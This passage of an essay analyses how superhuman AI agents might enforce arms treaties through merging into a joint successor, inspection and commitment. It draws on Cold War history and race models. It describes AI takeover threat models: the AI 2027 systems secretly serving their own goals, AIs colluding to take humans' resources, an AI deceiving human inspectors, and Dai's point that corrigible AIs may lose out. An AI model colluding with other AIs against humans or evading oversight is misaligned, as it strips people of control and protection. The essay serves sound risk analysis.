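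The other parties would have to confirm that the change had reached every running copy and that no unaltered copy remained on an undeclared machine. Fingerprints could confirm the change on declared machines, but they would not show that a change to a neural network does what the network's owner claims.

An agent might also bind itself too tightly. If B removes its ability to exceed the cap, it can't respond when an outsider to the treaty starts to build arms. If B keeps an exception for emergencies, it may be able to cause one in order to exceed the cap.

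### Building a joint successor

Dai's larger proposal is for the agents to stop being separate parties. He begins with two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade, but then they must pay for bargaining and contract enforcement, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these costs but creates agency costs, the losses from employees and managers pursuing their own interests.

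Two AI agents face the same choice, but Dai thinks merging would suit them much better. They would build a third agent as their joint successor and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The successor would try to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, which score every outcome by how good it is for each agent. It would have no interests of its own, so there would be no ongoing agency costs.

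The original AIs would need to check the successor only once, while they built it. Dai considers this much easier than proving which code an existing AI runs. Once the successor holds everything, there are no other parties left to inspect. He concludes that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single agent.

Building a joint successor would solve the problem of the shifting odds. If A and B build one this year that devotes half of the pot to each one's goal, each gets 5 over the ten years, and B will no longer exist next year to reopen the terms. Although B was about to become stronger, it accepts because A would otherwise attack now and leave it with 4.

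A merger would also remove the two agents' need to hold resources for defence against each other. In the first section's example, each agent needed 10 units for its goals but held 100 because it could not see the other's stock. The merged agent could serve both goals with 20 units, and a cap on its holdings would serve a purpose only if other agents remained.

In a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves. He was responding to the economist Robin Hanson's hope that capable machines would use the same laws among themselves as with people, and so respect human property. Dai also warned that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could probably not merge with one that doesn't, and so might lose out to AIs that can merge.

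### Objections to merging

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted that AIs will have explicit utility functions to average, because a system's goals may be encoded in a neural network in a form that is hard to write down. Dai answered that the agents could combine their goals without writing them down. They could isolate the parts of each network that encode its goals and train the successor on a weighted average of those parts' outputs, though they would probably have to look inside the networks to set the weights. He expected AIs that could separate their goals from the rest of the network to outcompete any that could not.

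The competition argument is about which designs would spread in the long run, so it does not help two agents with tangled goals settle a conflict this year. Each agent would also have a reason to present altered goals under which the outcomes it already expects are nearly worthless, so that the successor does more for it.

Hanson found it implausible that AIs would be vastly better at coordination, and argued that agents with perfectly matched values could still coordinate quite poorly. It seemed to Dai that most coordination costs come from differences in values, so he asked Hanson which other factors he had in mind. Dai added that designers or evolution will be able to explore many more kinds of mind than biology has, and that some of them are bound to coordinate better than humans do.

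An arms agreement has to meet a lower standard than the one Hanson and Dai were debating. Copies of a joint successor may duplicate work or misunderstand each other, as departments of a company do, and still have no reason to arm against one another.

Dividing the gains is a separate difficulty. In the example, any division that gives A between 4 and 6 of the ten years' pot is better for both than war, and the model does not determine which one they choose. A participant in the 2019 discussion called this kind of bargaining a major obstacle to human cooperation and said it applies to AIs too, but later added that AIs might fail at it less often if they were better than humans at establishing who would win a war. Dai thought enforcement was usually the larger obstacle. Large companies, for example, lose a great deal to shirking and internal politics because no one can enforce an agreement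 to stop. The two difficulties are connected because a permanent merger raises the stakes of the bargain. A party that accepts a poor share of a successor can't bargain again later, as it could after a ten-year treaty. Agents might therefore haggle longer over a merger than over a cap, and keep arming while they do.

An agent may also hold back some of its machines. In *AI 2027*, another scenario about superhuman AI, two sides address this by replacing their old systems in stages with a jointly designed one. Suppose each side has 100 units and A defects when 30 per cent of the replacement is complete. A then has 70 units against 130, made up of the other side's 100 and the 30 that A has already converted. At the start, the odds would have been even. Each further step makes defection worse for A, and once most machines run the new system, that system will search for hidden data centres.

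This works against a small reserve in a contest of strength. It works less well if one weapon from a hidden site could destroy everything, or if A planned the defection before the first step, when the sides were still equal.

The agents also check the successor only once. Inspectors who overlook a hidden factory on one visit may find it on the next, but a trick that A plants in the successor's design has to go unnoticed only during that one examination. The examination can last as long as the agents like, but neither agent can repair a mistake after shutting itself down.

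Dai himself pointed out that if agents rewrite themselves with a third party's help, the process may stop when two groups are left, because nobody remains to referee. Joint construction avoids this in principle, since each group watches the work itself. But both groups must then be able to recognise a planted trick, and no one can settle a disagreement about whether they have found one.

### The treaty in AI 2027

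*AI 2027* is fiction intended as a forecast, and one of its two endings includes a joint successor. By 2029 the United States and China have filled their arsenals with AI-designed weapons. Their AI systems propose a deal in which a new system, Consensus-1, replaces both of them and pursues the flourishing of both nations. The AIs design it and its hardware together, and under international monitoring both countries replace the chips that ran their old systems. The humans believe they have a treaty, but neither AI had the goals its makers intended, and Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals.

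In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, three AIs build a successor, Consensus-1, to enforce a public treaty and a secret division of outer space. Two of them get 50 and 25 per cent, and the third holds the remaining 25 per cent for the United States and its allies. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough chips that can run nothing else takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the computing used for AI and hope that undeclared machines amount to less than 5 per cent. The agents still need ordinary inspections to survive until Consensus-1 is ready.

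The scenarios show how the parts of a merger might fit together, but they are not evidence that it would work. The later scenario takes Consensus-1 from the earlier one, so their agreement adds little support. The later scenario's writer thought it equally plausible that the deal would fall through and lead to world war, and chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to model.

AI agents that stay separate still face the old problem of enforcing treaties. They have better tools than governments, such as retaliation programs that rivals can read, but each tool depends on a balance of strength that a discovery could upset. Agents that can merge would no longer need a higher power to hold them to their promises, but they would have only one chance to judge correctly what they had built together and what the other had kept back. States have formed unions too, but their citizens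 and armies outlived the signing and could later break away.

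## Whether transparency steadies competition or sharpens it

Agents that stay separate will be affected for years by what they learn from inspecting one another. Seeing a rival's real holdings may reassure an agent that had feared the worst, but it may also reveal a good moment to attack. The evidence for both effects comes from Cold War history and game theory, and nobody has tested either effect on superhuman agents.

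### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers within a few years, more than the United States. In July 1956 the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, began crossing Soviet territory, and its photographs showed far fewer bombers than the forecasts implied.

A second scare concerned missiles. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev said Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that by 1961, when the United States learned of the mistake, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By then satellites, which first returned film in August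 1960, had begun to photograph much more of the country than the U-2 ever did.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race if it had credibly shown its real numbers. Uncertainty about a rival's progress had also driven the race for the first atomic bomb. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

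But after analysts corrected the estimate of Soviet missiles, the American force kept growing, from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965. Worst-case guessing explains how the build-up began better than why it continued. The correction also exposed Soviet weakness. In October 1961 the American government announced how far ahead it was, and a year later it discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. Many historians think Khrushchev put them there partly to make up for the long-range missiles he lacked.

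Shared knowledge of strength can still remove one reason to fight. In the bargaining example from the first section, two equal sides that both overrated their chances could not agree on any split of the pot. If they could count each other's forces and see that the odds were even, they could settle. This does not solve the commitment problem, since the odds may change later.

In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions*, Kaplow (2022) argues that states in the nuclear non-proliferation regime follow the rules only as long as others do, but are often unsure whether others are complying. A record with few violations gradually reduces that doubt.

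Parties can do this even if they dislike each other. In his 1960 essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Schelling pointed out that ancient despots who hated one another exchanged hostages, drank from the same glass and even exchanged spies so that each side would receive authentic information. He wanted the superpowers to cooperate on the same basis to make war less likely and less destructive. He developed the approach with Morton Halperin in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961).

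### Knowing where to strike

RAND's 1959 study *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* states that attacking an enemy's forces would require intelligence about their "number and location", which inspectors also collect when they check compliance with a cap.

Suppose two agents each hold half of 100 units of resources. Going to war uses up 20 of the attacker's units, and the winner takes everything. While neither agent knows where the other keeps its forces, a surprise strike wins with probability 0.5. Attacking yields 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 units on average, less than the 50 each agent keeps in peace, so neither attacks.

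Now the agents open their sites to inspection, and each learns where all the other's forces are. A strike then wins with probability 0.9, so attacking yields 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70. This is more than peace yields, although neither agent has broken the cap or built anything new. Attacking is better than peace whenever a strike wins with probability above 0.7.

Mutual openness makes things worse, because each agent knows that the other can make the same calculation. An agent that waits and is struck first keeps only 10 units on average, even before subtracting the damage the war does to it. Each agent therefore has reason to attack both for gain and for fear of being attacked first.

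Fear of being attacked can lead an agent to strike first even when it would gain more from peace. Suppose inspection raises the chance of a successful strike only to 0.65. Attacking then yields 45, less than the 50 from peace. But an agent that suffers the first strike can expect only 35, so if A thinks B will strike with probability *q*, waiting is worth 50 − 15*q*. Once *q* exceeds one third, A does better to strike first. B may suspect that A is close to that point, which gives B a reason to strike. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational players could multiply a small initial danger in this way.

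### Forces that survive being found

Two agents that know each other's locations can stay at peace if enough of their forces would survive a strike. Suppose the chance of a successful strike falls linearly from 0.9 if none of the victim's located forces survive to 0.5 if all of them do. If half survive, the chance is 0.7 and attacking yields 50, the same as peace. If more than half survive, peace is better.

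The surviving forces can also deter an attack even if they can't win the war. If a strike still wins 90 per cent of the time, but the surviving forces always destroy 25 units of whatever the attacker ends up with, attacking yields 90 − 20 − 25 = 45. In this example, any retaliation that destroys more than 20 units is enough to deter an attack.

Cold war strategists worried about which weapons a side could protect. Pool (1961), in *On Escalation and Deterrence*, described a literature in which the "villains" were poorly protected weapons suited to striking first, because they tempted the other side to attack before those weapons could be used. American officials used this idea to test inspection schemes. In *Stability*, a declassified paper, they modelled surprise and retaliatory missile attacks to judge whether a scheme would make attack less attractive.

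In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argued that a limit on missiles should depend on how many would survive a first strike. This test can favour a higher cap over a lower one. For illustration, suppose each side has the same number of missiles, each attacking missile destroys one target with probability 0.8, and a side needs 100 survivors to deter an attack. A cap of 500 would leave 100 survivors on average, but a cap of 200 would leave only 40. Cutting from 500 to 200 would therefore make a first strike safer for the attacker, even though it would look like progress.

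Surveillance may help an attacker as well as a defender. In his 1960 essay, Schelling noted that a reconnaissance satellite could warn a defender or supply an attacker with targets, and that which of them it helped more might change within a year as weapons improved. He suggested that if both sides relied on missiles that moved by rail, they might agree to give up certain kinds of surveillance so that neither could track the other's trains.

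AI agents could protect themselves partly by storing copies of their weights in many places, but a stored copy cannot retaliate until it has a machine to run on. An agent would therefore need some weapons, power supplies and computing that could survive a strike on every listed site. Protecting this equipment conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which works only if rivals leave their machines easy to disable. The two could coexist if agents kept the factories and data centres needed for a breakout exposed, and protected a small force that could punish an attack but not conquer anyone. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the protected force stayed small.

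### Races in which knowledge adds danger

Even if nobody attacks, information about a rival's progress can make a competition more reckless. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The model works like this:

1. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, so precautions slow it down.
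3. The team with the highest score always wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

They then compared three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for two teams.

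| Enmity *e* | Range of capability *μ* | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

When two teams know each other's capabilities, how careful the leader is depends on the size of its lead. With a lead of at least *e*, it can take every precaution and still win. If its lead is smaller, the second team could overtake it by skipping precautions, so the leader skips some too. When each team knows only its own capability, only a weak team takes large risks, and a weak team rarely wins when capabilities vary widely.

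Armstrong and colleagues summarise their result as a "curse of too much information", but the third row of the table shows an exception. When enmity is low and capability matters little, two teams are safer if each knows both teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own. It is always at least as safe for neither team to know any capabilities, but a team that builds AI could hardly avoid learning its own.

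The model also assumes that the higher score always wins, whereas research involves luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead use a formula in which a lead only improves the odds. A team whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is and *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if *m* is 6 and 98 per cent if *m* is 20.

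Public knowledge leads rivals to compete less when it reveals a large gap between them, and to cut corners when it reveals that they are close. In a simulation with high enmity, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* exceeded about 6; below that, the reduction in competition outweighed the corner-cutting.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical races. The United States learned from the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret from 1979 and set off no race, although it might have if the weapons had been discovered. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and other differences between the countries could explain the outcomes.

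The finding matters for superhuman agents because a contest between them could be highly decisive. If one more discovery would settle it, an agent that learns its rival is a week behind has a strong reason to skip its own tests. But neither model includes a treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information may have a different role where agreements are possible, since each party can make its restraint depend on what the others do. Telling two agents that both have stopped a dangerous project is quite different from telling them how close each is to finishing it.

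### Binding yourself first

Agents that can read each other's code also compete over promises and threats. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes agents that choose every action by its expected consequences, whatever happened earlier. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat when resisting would be worse, so others have a reason to commit to threats before it does. He compares this to chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to throw away the steering wheel wins.

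In the earlier bargaining example, war gives each side 0.4 of the pot. If A rewrites its program to fight unless it gets 0.59, B reads the program and accepts 0.41, because war would give it only 0.4. B could have won 0.59 in the same way by binding itself first. If both bind themselves before reading the other's code, their demands add up to more than the pot, and they fight.

Agents are strongly tempted to bind themselves because yielding is barely better than fighting. Suppose each agent must decide whether to bind itself without knowing what the other has done, and two unbound agents split the pot equally. An agent that binds itself gains 0.09 if its rival is unbound and loses only 0.01 if its rival is bound. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent binds itself 90 per cent of the time, so both are bound and go to war 81 per cent of the time. Each gets about 0.42 on average, compared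 with 0.5 if neither had bound itself.

An agent commits first, in the sense that matters here, if it settles its own program before taking account of the other's, regardless of clock time. This can tempt an agent to commit before it has thought carefully about what it might meet. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but use different rules for what counts as a reasonable demand. When they meet many years later, each takes the other for a bully, and their commitments lock them into war.

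One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo answers that agents are under pressure to commit early, while they still know little. Another objection is that people rarely make ruinous threats. He replies that an AI could alter its code to make a lifelong vow, which humans find hard, and that others could check the vow more easily. He is still unsure how large the problem is.

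Yudkowsky doubts that capable agents would let whoever moved first take nearly everything. B could instead refuse greedy demands just often enough that A gains nothing by making them. If B thinks an equal split is fair and A demands 0.59, B can accept 52 per cent of the time and otherwise fight. A then expects slightly less than the 0.5 it could have had by asking for half. If A sincerely believes that 0.55 is fair, the same rule still leads to war, but about one time in three instead of every time.

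Kokotajlo accepts that properly rational agents would probably handle such cases well, but he is not confident that people will build AIs like that. He adds that threats are a poor strategy for an agent that expects others to resist them.

More readable code can steady competition or sharpen it, because it makes both fair rules and threats easier to see. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) considers irrevocable commitments that can respond to one another, as programs on a blockchain can. The parties then make all their decisions in a long contest when they choose their commitments, and afterwards they can only watch. In a review of related work, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that agents able to simulate each other can cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle, but simulation can also leave them worse off by making new threats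 possible. The experiments in which language models read each other's programs likewise produced both cooperation and exploitation.

An arms agreement could forbid binding threats for a fixed period while the agents bargain, but each would have to check that the other's program contained none. They would also have to agree on what counts as a threat, because "I will build if you build", the ordinary way to enforce a cap, is similar in form to "I will build unless you pay me".

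### What each side learns, and when

These effects depend on the kind of information that agents reveal.

| Information revealed | How it can steady competition | How it can sharpen competition |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the cap | Each agent sees that restraint is mutual | A false alarm can look like betrayal |
| Total strength | Agents stop guessing at the worst and agree on the odds of winning | A weak agent looks easy to beat, and close rivals may sprint |
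| Location of forces | Inspectors can check declarations on the spot | An attacker learns where to aim |
| Intentions | A frightened agent can show that it is not greedy | Rivals learn what it would concede and which threats would work |

Evidence of compliance has the fewest drawbacks, so a treaty should provide it while revealing as little else as possible. Proofs over committed records could show that an agent's total stays under the cap while hiding most of its locations. But if agents know that both comply and know nothing about what their permitted machines can do, they may still disagree about who would win a war.

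One-sided openness helps the side that sees more. In the strike example, if only A's forces are visible, B gains 70 from attacking while A would gain 30. A should then either close its sites or strengthen them before letting anyone in. *The Verification Issue*, a Heritage Foundation paper, argued that a milder version of this imbalance existed in the Cold War, because Moscow could learn much about American compliance from newspapers and congressional hearings while the Soviet system revealed far less. The foundation is a conservative think tank and was arguing for strict verification, but the difference between the two societies was real.

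Equal access may also affect the parties unequally. An agent with one huge data centre loses far more by disclosing the site's location than an agent with a thousand small ones loses by disclosing theirs. The parties might have to allow the first agent some protected machines in return for the information it gives up.

The order of disclosure also matters. Suppose each agent has ten sites, and revealing each one raises the chance of a successful strike by 0.04. Attacking is worthwhile only once six sites are known, because the chance of success then exceeds 0.7. The agents could reveal five sites each, move or harden their forces, and continue only when a strike on everything visible would fail. If they exchanged complete lists on the first day, both would be vulnerable before either could adapt.

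Gradual disclosure does not work for everything. Half of an agent's weights may be of little use to a rival, but a complete copy exposes the whole agent, and the agent cannot take the copy back. News of a breakthrough poses a similar problem, since a sudden announcement may start a race even after years of uneventful inspections. Agents could instead agree in advance that whoever approaches a dangerous threshold will pause and disclose the pause before its rivals learn how close it came.

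### Humans outside the agreement

A stable peace between AI agents may harm those outside it. Suppose two agents hold 35 units each and humans hold 30. Taking the humans' share would use up 6 of the agents' units, for a joint net gain of 24. While the agents distrust each other, neither dares to send its forces against the humans, because its rival could attack the machines left behind. If inspection lets the agents verify a promise not to attack each other, the humans lose this protection, and each agent can gain 12 units.

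Yudkowsky argues that humans could not take part in agreements among superintelligent AIs because humans cannot reason reliably about the AIs' code. In a world with 20 superintelligences and humanity, he thinks the natural outcome would be that the 20 cooperate with one another and leave humans out, even if their goals differ.

An agent might bind itself not to attack anyone who can inspect its code and has verifiably made the same promise. Humans fail both conditions, because they have no program that another party can read, and a government that makes a promise today may be out of office in five years. A proof-seeking agent would respond to them by building beyond the cap, as it would with any party that offers no proof, even if it didn't dislike them.

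Speed would add to the human side's disadvantage. Two agents that exchange thousands of proposals an hour could settle the terms between two meetings of a human delegation, and each exchange would give the agents a chance to protect their own interests. Kokotajlo draws a parallel with the European powers, which fought one another constantly but divided much of Africa and Asia among themselves fairly peacefully. The rules that Europeans used with each other did not protect local rulers.

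The colonial parallel is open to dispute. Colonial powers often fought each other over territory and took local allies, and some peoples did better than others partly because of the side they chose. AI systems with partly human-friendly goals might form a coalition around those goals and protect humans from the rest. And if AIs develop slowly within human laws and markets, they may come to rely on arrangements that include people. The usual reply is that agents strong enough to do without those arrangements could negotiate new ones among themselves.

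AIs may also not find it easy to trust one another. Richard Ngo, who questioned whether agents could merge their goals, suggested that cooperation might be harder for AIs than for humans. Code that can copy itself anywhere can break a promise and disappear, and AIs could differ in their goals and thinking much more than people do. Systems that handle each request separately, keep no memory and do not know who sent the request would have little opportunity to conspire, but agents that can sign a long-term treaty do not work this way.

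The argument for excluding humans is therefore strongest where agents can best verify one another. If agents cannot prove anything about one another, humans are not the only party they cannot trust, and rivalry among the agents may continue to protect humans. Humans lose that protection if agents can build a joint successor or read one another reliably, unless humans have a place in the agreement.

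Humans could meet some of the conditions for joining an agreement. Agents can count human-owned chips, meter human power stations and hold human deposits as easily as they can those of another AI, and a cap that depends on checking machines does not require reading human minds. Humans would find it harder to check the agents, because they would have to know that the agents' reports were honest and their code safe. They could send an AI to inspect, but they would first need to verify that it served them, and a rival AI would have a strong incentive to deceive them about that.

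During the cold war, better pictures of the other side helped to end some false fears, and weapons that could survive an attack made it safer to be seen. AI agents would also risk attack by revealing where their machines are, and could reduce that risk by revealing less and protecting more. Readable code changes the problem, because agents could use it both to show good intentions and to make threats they cannot withdraw. Smaller states have long feared deals between great powers, but they could at least understand the terms and sometimes find a great power willing to object, while humans might be unable to do either when AI agents make deals with each other.
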